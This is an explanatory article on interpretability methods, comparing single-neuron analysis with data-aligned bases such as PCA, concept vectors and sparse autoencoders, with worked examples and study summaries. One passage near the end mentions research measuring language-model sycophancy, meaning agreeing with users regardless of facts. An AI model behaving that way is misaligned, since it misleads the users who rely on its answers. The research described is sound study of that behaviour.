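# Data-aligned bases for neural network layers as an alternative to single neurons

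## Layers, neurons and directions

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer and produces a new one. Interpretability researchers try to establish what the intermediate numbers represent, partly so that people can check a model's reasons as well as its answers. Much of their work examines one neuron at a time, which means picking one number in a layer's list and looking for what in the input makes it large. They can also compute new axes from how the whole list varies over a dataset, and look for what in the input produces large values along each axis. The case for using these axes rests on simple geometry, which can be shown with two neurons.

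### What a layer computes

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, an image classifier in which that function is the ReLU: it leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant b, the neuron's output is

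max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

A neuron's output for a given input is its activation. The activations of all the neurons in a layer, listed in a fixed order, form the layer's activation vector for that input.

A convolutional layer in an image network applies the same weights across the picture, so each set of weights produces a grid of activations, called a feature map or channel. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) follows the common usage, in which "neuron" refers to both the units of an ordinary layer and the elements of these maps. To represent the layer's activations as a vector, an analyst can concatenate all the grid values or average each map to get one number per channel. Averaging gives a much shorter vector but loses where in the picture the response occurred.

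A layer's activation vector with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. A dataset becomes a cloud of such points. In a plain stack of layers, the part of the network that produces the vector is a function φ that maps an input x to its point, and the rest is a function ψ that maps the point to the output, so the whole network is f(x) = ψ(φ(x)). The output depends on where the point lies, not on the axes used to describe its position.

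### One space, many sets of axes

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B, and four photographs produce the activation vectors (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 5) and (5, 4). If we plot A horizontally and B vertically, the four points lie close to the rising diagonal. The two neuron directions form a basis, which is a set of axes that gives every point exactly one set of coordinates. They are also orthogonal, or at right angles to each other.

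Turning both axes by 45 degrees gives one new axis along the diagonal, where A and B rise together, and another across it, where A rises as B falls. Both new axes are directions as Olah and colleagues use the word, meaning linear combinations of neurons. A point's coordinate on a new axis is its projection, the position where a perpendicular from the point meets the axis. To calculate it, we multiply each activation by the matching component of a vector of length one along the axis, then add the results. The point (4, 5) has projections (4 + 5)/√2, about 6.36, and (4 − 5)/√2, about −0.71. Rewriting every point in this way is a change of basis, which loses no information because turning the axes back restores the old coordinates.

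The new coordinates do differ usefully in how they divide up the variance, which is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Over the four photographs, A and B each have a variance of 2.5. Their covariance is 2. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, as the average product of their differences from their means. In the new coordinates, the variance is 4.5 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it, and the covariance is zero. The total variance is 5 in either basis, but in the new one a single number per photograph, its position along the diagonal, accounts for 90 percent of it.

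The turned axes are a variance-aligned basis for this tiny dataset. In a layer with thousands of neurons, nobody can pick the angle by eye, so the axes are computed with the singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method. But variance depends only on the activations, not on how later layers use them. The later layers might rely mainly on the small difference between A and B, and then the less variable axis would matter more.

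The neuron axes can still have a special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts them with the coordinates of word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents words. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, gives a model that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates, so there is no reason to study those coordinates one at a time. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs changes the result. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes of such a layer a privileged basis. Training may push meaningful directions towards these axes, but the directions may not end up aligned with them, and an analyst can still describe the trained model's activations in any other basis.

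### Features and the directions that carry them

Researchers hope to find a feature along an axis. Olah and colleagues define a feature broadly, as a single number that depends on the input. One of their examples is the curve detector, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels in a particular orientation.

Researchers have found it hard to agree on a tighter definition of a feature, and Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first counts any function of the input, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding model has learned about chemistry that chemists don't yet know. The third, which they prefer, counts the properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit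 that this version is slightly circular, and they advise against settling on any definition too early.

They are more confident about how networks represent features, which they think is mostly linear. Each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known example is from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A direction that corresponds to one property people can recognise is called a concept vector. For example, if activations move along a direction as a picture becomes more striped, that direction is a concept vector for stripes.

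Many neurons don't match any single property. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activate it and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets, with no subtle trait common to all of them. A neuron or direction that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A likely example is in InceptionV1, where a neuron in one layer detects cars by looking for wheels below and windows above. The connections to the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, leaving no neuron dedicated to cars. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

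Elhage and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by training a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90 percent of the inputs, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

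Features can share dimensions as long as they are rarely active at the same time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, as it is when none are active.

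Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition is present. Shi and colleagues align two features with two neuron axes, then rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still orthogonal, and reversing the rotation separates them perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition of superposition that requires the feature directions, rather than the neurons, to overlap, and a single decoding procedure to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) gives another cause. In an experiment with more neurons than features, the vector for "red" also meant "not green" and "not blue", because training favoured opposed directions for mutually exclusive concepts.

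If the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, some orthogonal basis gives each feature its own axis, but this is impossible when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, because a space of d dimensions can have only d axes at right angles.

### From the user's concepts to the layer's own directions

The search for meaningful directions began with concepts that people chose in advance. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) asked the user to gather examples of a concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random images. They ran both sets through the network, trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activation vectors, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. They called this direction a concept activation vector and used it to measure how strongly a move towards "striped"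 raised the network's score for "zebra". The method required little expertise and no retraining of the network, and in some experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

Its weakness is that it can test only the concepts somebody proposes. Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, describe this as experimenter bias, because users test the concepts they already expect to matter and neglect the rest. Nobody can list every possible concept, and in biology or chemistry the relevant ones may have no clear definition yet. For example, Graziani and colleagues found a direction relevant to a classifier's "police van" class that responded to both police vans and dogs, a connection few people would think to test.

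Even for a well-chosen concept, the computed direction can depend on which labelled photographs are used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed vectors for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, using two different collections of labelled photographs. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, with an average score above 85 percent on a measure where guessing gets 50. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the contents of the collections differ. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of the images in one and 0.5 percent in the other. So a direction that separates striped pictures from the rest is only one candidate for the network's own direction for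 stripes, if it has one.

Graziani and colleagues turned the procedure round and asked whether the layer's activations could supply the directions, leaving people to name them afterwards. In an interview, AIhub's *Exploring layers in deep learning models* (2023), Graziani described the aim as a new basis for the latent space, aligned with the variance of the training data, from which regions with a single meaning are easier to isolate. The method has three steps:

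1. Decompose the activation vectors of the whole dataset into orthogonal axes, ordered by how much the data vary along them.
2. Rank those axes by output sensitivity, that is, by how much the model's output changes when an activation vector moves along each one.
3. Group the inputs that project most strongly onto each top-ranked axis and, where they fall into unrelated groups, replace the axis with a separate vector for each group.

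The last step gives up orthogonality where necessary, to try to cope with superposition. People then look at the pictures and decide what each vector stands for, but the directions have already been found, so their judgement can't exclude an unexpected one. The method's dependence on data is harder to avoid, and Graziani and colleagues count it among the main limitations. The result from Ramaswamy and colleagues is a reason to take this seriously, although it concerns vectors derived from labelled examples.

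A basis can also come from a layer's weight matrices alone. Its axes show which directions the weights amplify most, whether or not real inputs produce activations there. A basis computed from activations shows where the activations for a particular dataset lie, so it can change with the dataset even when the network stays the same.

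## Why single neurons are often poor units

Neuron axes are privileged in some parts of a network but not in others, depending on the architecture. Where they are privileged, experiments can test how closely features line up with them.

### When a layer can be rotated

The freedom to change the coordinates of word embeddings also exists between any two layers with no nonlinear function between them. Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂. The output is W₂W₁x. Now take any rotation matrix Q. Its transpose Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, so applying Q and then Qᵀ changes nothing. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Qᵀ, the output becomes

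(W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

which is what it was before. If a feature happened to lie along a single neuron in such a layer, that would be largely a coincidence.

A ReLU between the two layers removes this freedom. For example, let Q be the quarter turn that sends (a, b) to (−b, a). A ReLU leaves the point (3, 1) unchanged because both numbers are positive. If we apply Q first, we get (−1, 3), which the ReLU changes to (0, 3), and turning back gives (3, 0). Later weights cannot recover the lost second number, because (3, 2) also ends up at (3, 0).

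We can still reorder the neurons, or multiply one neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing what the network computes. Both changes keep the same set of axes. The neuron axes of a ReLU layer are therefore a privileged basis, in the sense that the only rotations we can apply before the ReLU and undo after it without changing the result are those that reorder the axes.

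In a convolutional network, the ReLU acts on each channel separately, so the channels are a privileged basis. This is true of the ReLU's inputs as well as its outputs, because each input has its own cut-off at zero. Graziani and colleagues analyse pooled vectors, which average each channel over the image. These vectors keep the channels as their natural axes, because rotating vectors and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging them and then rotating.

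A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has both kinds of space. Each word or word fragment has a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The layers do this through weight matrices, which can absorb a rotation and its reverse just as W₁ and W₂ did. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the residual stream as having, to a first approximation, no privileged basis. Inside the transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which are ordinary layers of neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are privileged. There is thus little reason to study a single coordinate of the residual stream, and the debate over neurons in language models is mostly about the MLP blocks.

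A privileged basis makes it possible for features to align with neurons, but it doesn't explain why training would align them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Three neurons divide their space into eight regions according to which of their three sums are positive. The ReLU leaves the all-positive region unchanged and collapses the all-negative region to a point. It flattens the three regions with two positive sums onto planes and the three with one positive sum onto single axes. For inputs in those last three regions, one neuron carries all the information that remains.

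A neuron that is often active alone should therefore be easier to interpret than one that is usually active with many others. Klindt and colleagues tested this in the image classifier ResNet50, using an automated score for how similar the images that most activate a neuron look. Neurons whose activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer scored lower, as expected. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the geometric argument.

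### Neurons against random directions

If neuron axes mean something, they should be easier to interpret than random axes. But an influential early paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), reported finding no distinction between individual high-level neurons and random linear combinations of them. On this view, meaningful directions are everywhere in the latent space, so an analyst who finds a "lamp neuron" has learned little about that neuron in particular.

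Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, put this to a quantitative test. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. They then treated every neuron (here meaning a whole channel) as a crude detector for every concept:

1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that it exceeds only 0.5 percent of the time.
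2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the picture and mark the area above the threshold.
3. Compare that area with the area labelled as, say, "lamp". The score is the area in both divided by the area in either, summed over the dataset.

A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04. If it exceeded the threshold for several concepts, it was matched only to the one with the highest score. A layer's interpretability was the number of different concepts its neurons detected. The threshold is lenient, since the overlap only has to exceed 4% of the combined area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable.

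They also asked human raters whether the labels fitted. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters had already agreed with human-written descriptions of 194 of the 256 neurons. For those neurons, raters judged 71 percent of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91 percent of the human ones. The figure for automatic labels fell to 37 percent in the first layer, where the list of concepts had few good words for what the neurons detect.

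In their main experiment, Bau and colleagues used the fifth layer of a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 205 types of scene. They randomly rotated the layer's 256-dimensional space and scored the rotated axes as they had scored the neurons. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80 percent. They also tried rotating only part of the way to the random axes, and the count fell further as the rotation grew. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested.

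The rotation did not damage the classifier. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations after the ReLU, where the quarter-turn problem does not arise. If Q is the rotation matrix, r is the rotated activation vector and g is the rest of the network, a new final stage g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) rotates the vector back and gives the original output. So the match between neurons and concepts comes from how training arranged the layer, and an analyst could not have inferred it from the network's accuracy.

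This is the best evidence that neurons deserve attention, and it contradicts the view that any direction would work as well. But it has two limits. A neuron can score only for concepts on the list, so a direction for an unlisted concept counts as uninterpretable. More importantly, random axes are a weak baseline. A random direction in this layer mixes all 256 neurons, typically with a weight of about 1/16 on each, so it is as likely to miss a meaningful direction between neurons as one along a neuron. The experiment shows that neurons are more interpretable than random axes, but not whether some carefully chosen axes would be more interpretable than neurons.

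Alignment also varies with how the network is trained. When Bau and colleagues trained the same architecture three more times from different random starting weights, its neurons detected similar numbers of concepts. When they added batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's activations during training, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 percent, but the neurons detected significantly fewer concepts. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the layer's axes, which would have an effect similar to their random rotations.

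Bau and colleagues also widened the layer from 256 neurons to 768, with some changes to the later layers. Many more concept detectors appeared, while accuracy stayed almost the same. We would expect this from superposition, since features that had to share neurons could now have their own. But widening the layer again, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number of concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of its ability to separate concepts, or that recognising scenes may require only a limited number of them.

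### Features that lie between neurons

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, studied neurons in Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1. They collected the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron they studied in Mixed_7b, a 2,048-channel layer near the output.

The images that activate neuron 35 most strongly are mostly of apples and sports scenes, though three others contain a net-like pattern. When O'Mahony and colleagues generated an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, the result was unrecognisable. They then grouped the top images by the similarity of their activation vectors and averaged the vectors in each group. This gave one direction for apples and another for sport, neither of which lies along any single neuron. Images generated for these directions were much clearer. The apple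 image showed round shapes with a hollow where the stem sits, and the sport image showed large green areas like playing fields.

Other neurons in the layer are less mixed. Neuron 16 responds to elliptical shapes in many kinds of object, and the grouping procedure found only one group. Neuron 1 responds to underwater pictures, which the procedure divided into general scenes, such as coral, and pictures of scuba divers. With a looser similarity requirement, it merged the two groups. So the number of concepts a neuron responds to, and whether it counts as polysemantic, depend partly on how finely the analyst divides concepts. O'Mahony and colleagues found some mixing in most of the neurons they analysed. They had expected this layer to encode complex concepts, so the proportion may not hold for earlier layers.

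They also measured how closely the images in each group matched the group's direction, and found a much better match than with the neuron axis, even for neuron 16. The comparison slightly favors the directions, because each one is the average of the activation vectors it is compared with. Still, it shows that an image of an ellipse activates a pattern of neurons, of which neuron 16 is only one part.

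Graziani and colleagues tested for alignment more systematically. They calculated the cosine similarity between each of 100 concept vectors from their own method and every neuron axis, and repeated this in five layers of Inception v3. The similarity was always below 0.5. They conclude that the concepts their method finds are not individual neurons.

That conclusion is sound, but the figure is weaker evidence that the concepts are independent of the neurons. For a vector of length one, the cosine with a neuron axis is the vector's component for that neuron, and its square is the neuron's share of the vector's squared length. Cosines below 0.5 therefore mean that each neuron accounts for less than a quarter of the squared length. In a layer of 2,048 channels, however, a random direction would have typical components of about 0.02, and its largest would be around 0.08. A concept vector with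 a component of 0.4 would pass the test while depending far more on one neuron than a random direction would. The method also looks for directions of high variance, which can easily combine many neurons, so some misalignment would be likely even if the network represented a few features with single neurons.

Templeton and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, where they work. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. It learned about a million directions, which they call features, in the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream collects the outputs of all the earlier MLP blocks, so each feature might simply have been passing on the activity of one earlier neuron, in which case the autoencoder would only have recovered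 single neurons.

Templeton and colleagues correlated the activity of each feature in a random sample with that of every neuron in every preceding layer. For 82 percent of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. At a correlation of 0.3, a linear prediction from the neuron would account for only 9 percent of the variance in the feature's activity. The researchers also inspected the best matches for a random set of features and saw almost no resemblance between what activated the feature and what activated the neuron.

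The figure shows that, for most of these features, no single neuron would serve as a substitute. An analyst who examined every earlier neuron would probably not have found them. A neuron can still play a part in a feature with which it has a low correlation. If a neuron responds to both apples and sport, for example, its activity will correlate only weakly with a feature for apples, because much of the time it is responding to something else.

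### Neurons against learned directions

Learned directions can differ from neurons without being easier for people to understand. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they are easier to understand, using human participants. The 2026 revision reports three online experiments with 481 people and 16,835 responses, covering two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

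In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or learned direction, nine contrasting images, and two images in the middle. The participant had to pick the middle image that shared a visual pattern with the strongly activating set. This is easier when the nine strongly activating images have something obvious in common than when they show, for example, apples and football pitches. Each participant was tested on only neurons or only learned directions, and completed 40 trials after nine practice trials. The measure of interpretability was the proportion of correct choices.

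Colin and colleagues tested 80 neurons from each classifier, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16. They found a learned direction to compare with each neuron by the following steps:

1. Select the 300 images that most strongly activate the neuron.
2. Use non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the layer's activations for these images as sums of ten learned directions. Neither the directions nor the amounts can be negative, which suits activations that have passed through a ReLU.
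3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.

Participants did consistently better with the learned directions across the experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues also identified a confound involving the meaning of the images in the standard version of the task, and introduced a control to reduce it.

The study also shows how the choice of axes can distort a comparison between networks. For each learned direction d in a layer of p neurons, Colin and colleagues calculated

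(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the components and ‖d‖₂ is the vector's length. The result is 1 when the direction lies along a single neuron and 0 when it draws equally on all of them. In a layer of four neurons, a direction split equally between two would score about 0.59. ResNet50's directions were less aligned with its neurons than VGG16's, which Colin and colleagues interpret as greater superposition. When participants judged neurons, this hid the difference between the networks. When they judged learned directions, ResNet50 proved the more interpretable.

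Some features of the design favour the learned directions. Each came from a small factorisation built around one neuron's top images, so the 80 directions don't form a basis for any layer and can't together describe everything a layer represents. The score also measures how easily people recognise a common pattern, which is only part of understanding what a direction does in the network. Still, the study provides direct evidence from many people on the comparison that the rotation experiment left open.

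Klindt and colleagues reached a similar result without human participants. They scored each direction by the average similarity of its five most activating images, with visual similarity measured by another neural network. The score agreed reasonably well with earlier human judgements for early layers of ResNet50 but less well for later ones, so they confined most of their analysis to an early layer of 256 neurons in a version of the network trained on small images of ten kinds of object. They looked for directions with k-means clustering, which groups nearby activation vectors and takes the centre of each group. These directions scored higher than the neurons and higher than directions from a sparse autoencoder, non-negative matrix factorisation and principal component analysis, which produces a variance-aligned basis.

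Two details weaken this result. Clustering groups images that the network represents similarly, and the score is higher for directions whose top images look similar, so the comparison favors clusters. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and neurons when they repeated the analysis on untrained networks with random weights. At least part of the advantage must therefore come from the images or the architecture, and a higher score alone does not show that the network has learned a feature in that direction.

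For language models, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 sparse-autoencoder features with 100 MLP neurons, all chosen at random. A separate model, Claude 3 Opus, explained each one from examples of text that activated it, then used the explanation to predict its activity on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for the features than for the neurons. Templeton and colleagues also read examples for 50 of each themselves and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

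More recent work gives reason to be careful with automated scores of this kind. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained sparse autoencoders on image models in 27 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder type, and compared several measures of quality. One was based on the similarity of the images that activate a feature. Another, like Templeton and colleagues' test, asked a language model to explain a feature and predict its activity. Both are meant to measure interpretability, but the two did not appear to correlate. The second correlated with people's answers in a small survey (0.62), but the survey covered so few images that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

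Chiaburu and colleagues describe the wider evidence on sparse autoencoder features as inconclusive, since some studies find them more interpretable than neurons while others find them unstable. Features that score better than neurons on one automated measure may not do so on another. For image classifiers, the human results from Colin and colleagues are therefore more persuasive evidence that well-chosen directions can improve on neurons.

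### Between the neurons and the random axes

These findings fit together if many features combine a few neurons each. For example, a feature direction that draws equally on five neurons in a layer of 256 has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of the five. That is low enough for Graziani and colleagues' test to class it as something other than a neuron. Its cosine with a random direction would typically be only about 0.06. Looking at one of the five neurons would therefore give a partial and probably confusing view of the feature, looking along a random direction would show almost nothing of it, and looking along the feature direction itself would give the clearest view.

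Klindt and colleagues found some support for this picture by adding the activity of neurons in pairs. Most pairs were harder to interpret than the better of the two neurons alone, as expected if combining neurons at random mainly blurs them. But a good fraction were easier to interpret, and correlated neurons tended to combine better. Neurons that were already clear benefited least from pairing, which suggests that some features lie close to single neurons and that an analyst gains nothing by using other directions for those features.

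Bau and colleagues showed that a rotation can destroy most of the correspondence between axes and concepts without changing a single prediction. A variance-aligned basis is also a rotation of the neuron axes, with the angle determined by the data, and singular value decomposition does nothing to preserve a neuron that already has a clear meaning. The new axes should therefore be compared with the neurons they replace, since even an unhelpful basis might do better than random directions.

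## Computing a basis from a layer's activations

Computing a variance-aligned basis is standard and takes a few lines of code in most programming languages. The result depends on earlier choices about which activation vectors to include, whether to subtract their mean, and how to scale each neuron.

### The singular value decomposition

Suppose a layer has d neurons and we run N inputs through the network. We stack the N activation vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Φ with d rows and N columns, so each row holds one neuron's activations over the whole dataset. We then average the columns to get the mean activation vector μ and subtract μ from every column. This moves the centre of the cloud of points to the origin without changing its shape. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the centred matrix X into three others:

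X = UΣVᵀ

- U has d rows and d columns. Its columns, u₁ to u_d, are the new axes. Each has length one, is orthogonal to the others, and has one component per neuron.
- Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The value σᵢ measures how widely the points spread along uᵢ.
- V has one row per input. Multiplying the entry in row j and column i by σᵢ gives the position of input j on axis uᵢ.

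The columns of V are also orthogonal, so the inputs' positions on any two of the new axes are uncorrelated. Because we subtracted the mean, the columns of U are principal components, and the procedure is principal component analysis (PCA). Many software libraries take one input per row, which swaps the roles of U and V. Graziani and colleagues put inputs in columns, but Kim and You (2023) put them in rows in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, so their axes are in V.

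We can reach the same axes through the covariance matrix, C = XXᵀ/N. It has d rows and d columns, with the neurons' variances on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere. If we substitute UΣVᵀ for X, the two copies of V cancel, which leaves

Cuᵢ = λᵢuᵢ, where λᵢ = σᵢ²/N.

Multiplying uᵢ by C scales it by a factor λᵢ without turning it, so uᵢ is an eigenvector of C and λᵢ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is also the variance of the data along uᵢ, and dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that direction's share of the variance. This sum equals the total variance of the neurons because rotating the axes doesn't change distances. Some programs divide by N − 1 instead of N, which rescales every variance equally and doesn't change the axes or the shares.

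### Four photographs worked through

Suppose a ReLU layer has two neurons, and four photographs produce the activation vectors (12, 6), (6, 0), (10, 2) and (8, 4). Their mean is (9, 3). Subtracting it gives (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the covariance matrix is

C = [[5, 4], [4, 5]].

Each neuron has a variance of 5, half the total, so we can't rank the neurons by variance. Multiplying (1, 1) by C gives (9, 9), and multiplying (1, −1) by C leaves it unchanged, so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The axis (1, 1)/√2, at 45 degrees to both neurons, has 90 percent of the variance, and the axis (1, −1)/√2 has the other 10 percent. The singular values are √(4 × 9) = 6 and √(4 × 1) = 2.

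On the first axis, the first two photographs are at about 4.24 and −4.24, and the other two are at zero. On the second axis, the first two are at zero, and the other two are at about 1.41 and −1.41. An analyst would therefore interpret the first axis by comparing the first photograph with the second.

The calculation does not determine which end of an axis is positive. If we reverse the signs of both u₁ and the matching column of V, their product stays the same, so the factorisation is equally valid. Two programs can therefore return opposite signs for the same data. The sign matters when people look only at the inputs with the largest projections, because it determines whether they see the first photograph or the second. Graziani and colleagues group the inputs with the highest coefficients on each axis, so the sign affects which images enter the groups. Their output-sensitivity score is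 unaffected, because it multiplies two numbers that both change sign when the axis is reversed.

The simplest remedy is to examine both ends of each axis. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) did this for ten principal components in each of three language models, to study their tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. The researchers multiplied each direction and its negative by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next words. One end favoured analytical words such as "reasoning" and "fact", while the other favoured words of agreement such as "indeed", along with fragments of computer code that had no clear connection to sycophancy. An analyst therefore needs to interpret the negative end separately instead of assuming it means the opposite of what the positive end seems to mean.

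### Why the first k directions are the best k

An analyst may want to describe the activations with far fewer numbers than there are neurons. If we keep only the first k axes, we replace each activation vector φ with the nearest point that those axes can reach:

μ + u₁(u₁ᵀ(φ − μ)) + … + u_k(u_kᵀ(φ − μ)).

No other choice of k directions gives a smaller total squared error. Kun (2016), in *Singular Value Decomposition Part 2*, defines the best k-dimensional subspace as the one that minimises the sum of the squared distances from the points to it. By Pythagoras, each centred point's squared length equals the squared length of its projection onto the subspace plus its squared distance from the subspace. The points' lengths are fixed, so minimising the squared distances also maximises the variance inside the subspace.

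Now take any k orthogonal directions of length one, and let cᵢ be the squared length of uᵢ's projection onto the subspace they span. The variance inside the subspace is

c₁λ₁ + c₂λ₂ + … + c_dλ_d.

Each cᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to k. The weighted sum of the eigenvalues is therefore largest when cᵢ is 1 for the k largest eigenvalues and 0 for the rest, which gives the subspace spanned by u₁ to u_k. The columns of any rank-k matrix lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so projecting X onto the span of u₁ to u_k also gives its best rank-k approximation. The total squared error is the sum of the discarded σᵢ².

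In the four-photograph example, keeping only the first axis reproduces the first two photographs' vectors exactly and moves the other two to the mean, (9, 3). The squared error is 2 + 2 = 4, which is σ₂². If we kept neuron A's activation and replaced neuron B's with its mean, the error would be 20.

This result is about reconstructing activation vectors. Squared error weights all directions equally, regardless of how much they affect the output, so Graziani and colleagues rerank the axes by output sensitivity.

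### What happens without centring

SVD also works on the original matrix Φ, but it then measures squared distance from the origin and not from the mean. The matrix whose eigenvectors it finds is

ΦΦᵀ/N = C + μμᵀ.

*An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) uses this identity to relate the two sets of axes. The extra term, μμᵀ, adds ‖μ‖² to the squared spread along the mean's direction and nothing in perpendicular directions. If ‖μ‖ is large, this can turn the leading axis towards the mean.

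For the four photographs, the sum is [[86, 31], [31, 14]]. Its leading eigenvector is at about 20 degrees to neuron A's axis, instead of 45, and the mean is at about 18. This axis accounts for 97.5 percent of the squared distance from the origin but only 76 percent of the variance, compared with 90 percent for the axis at 45 degrees. It mostly describes the photographs all activating neuron A more than neuron B, which doesn't help tell them apart.

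Kim and You give a condition under which the leading uncentred axis must be close to the mean. In terms of variances, the squared cosine of the angle between them is at least

1 − (λ₁ − λ_d)/‖μ‖².

The example has ‖μ‖² = 90 and λ₁ − λ₂ = 8, so the angle can be at most about 17 degrees, and its actual value is about 2 degrees. The pull towards the mean is strongest when the activations are far from the origin relative to their spread.

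ReLU layers are prone to this because their activations are never negative, so any neuron that is ever active has a positive mean. Honeine also notes that, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the leading eigenvector of a matrix with no negative entries has only positive components under mild conditions. Without centring, the leading axis of a ReLU layer therefore gives every neuron a weight of the same sign and largely measures how active the layer is overall. The remaining axes must be at right angles to it, so centring affects them too.

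Some people don't subtract the mean and instead discard the first axis, because they assume it only represents the mean. Kim and You call this a folk belief and find that it holds approximately under some conditions. It fails for the four photographs, where the remaining axis has only 24 percent of the variance. It also fails if the mean lies along the leading principal component. Kim and You show that the decompositions with and without subtraction then have the same axes and differ only in the first singular value, so discarding the first axis discards the direction along which the inputs differ most.

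Leaving the mean in doesn't always do much harm. When Kim and You compared PCA with and without centring on a classic dataset of flower measurements, the plots were very similar, though most points moved a little. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) found that the leading uncentred axis was almost parallel to the mean in practice, and that its measure of how much PCA compresses data was nearly the same with either method. But subtracting the mean takes so little computation that there is little reason to skip it when the aim is to describe variance.

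Graziani and colleagues describe their singular vectors as aligned with the variance, but they apply SVD to Φ and don't mention centring it first. The shorter workshop version, *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), doesn't mention centring either. Anyone reproducing their results should check whether their published code, a toolkit called CDISCO, subtracts the mean before it computes the axes. If it doesn't, the first singular vector probably represents the average image more than any difference between images.

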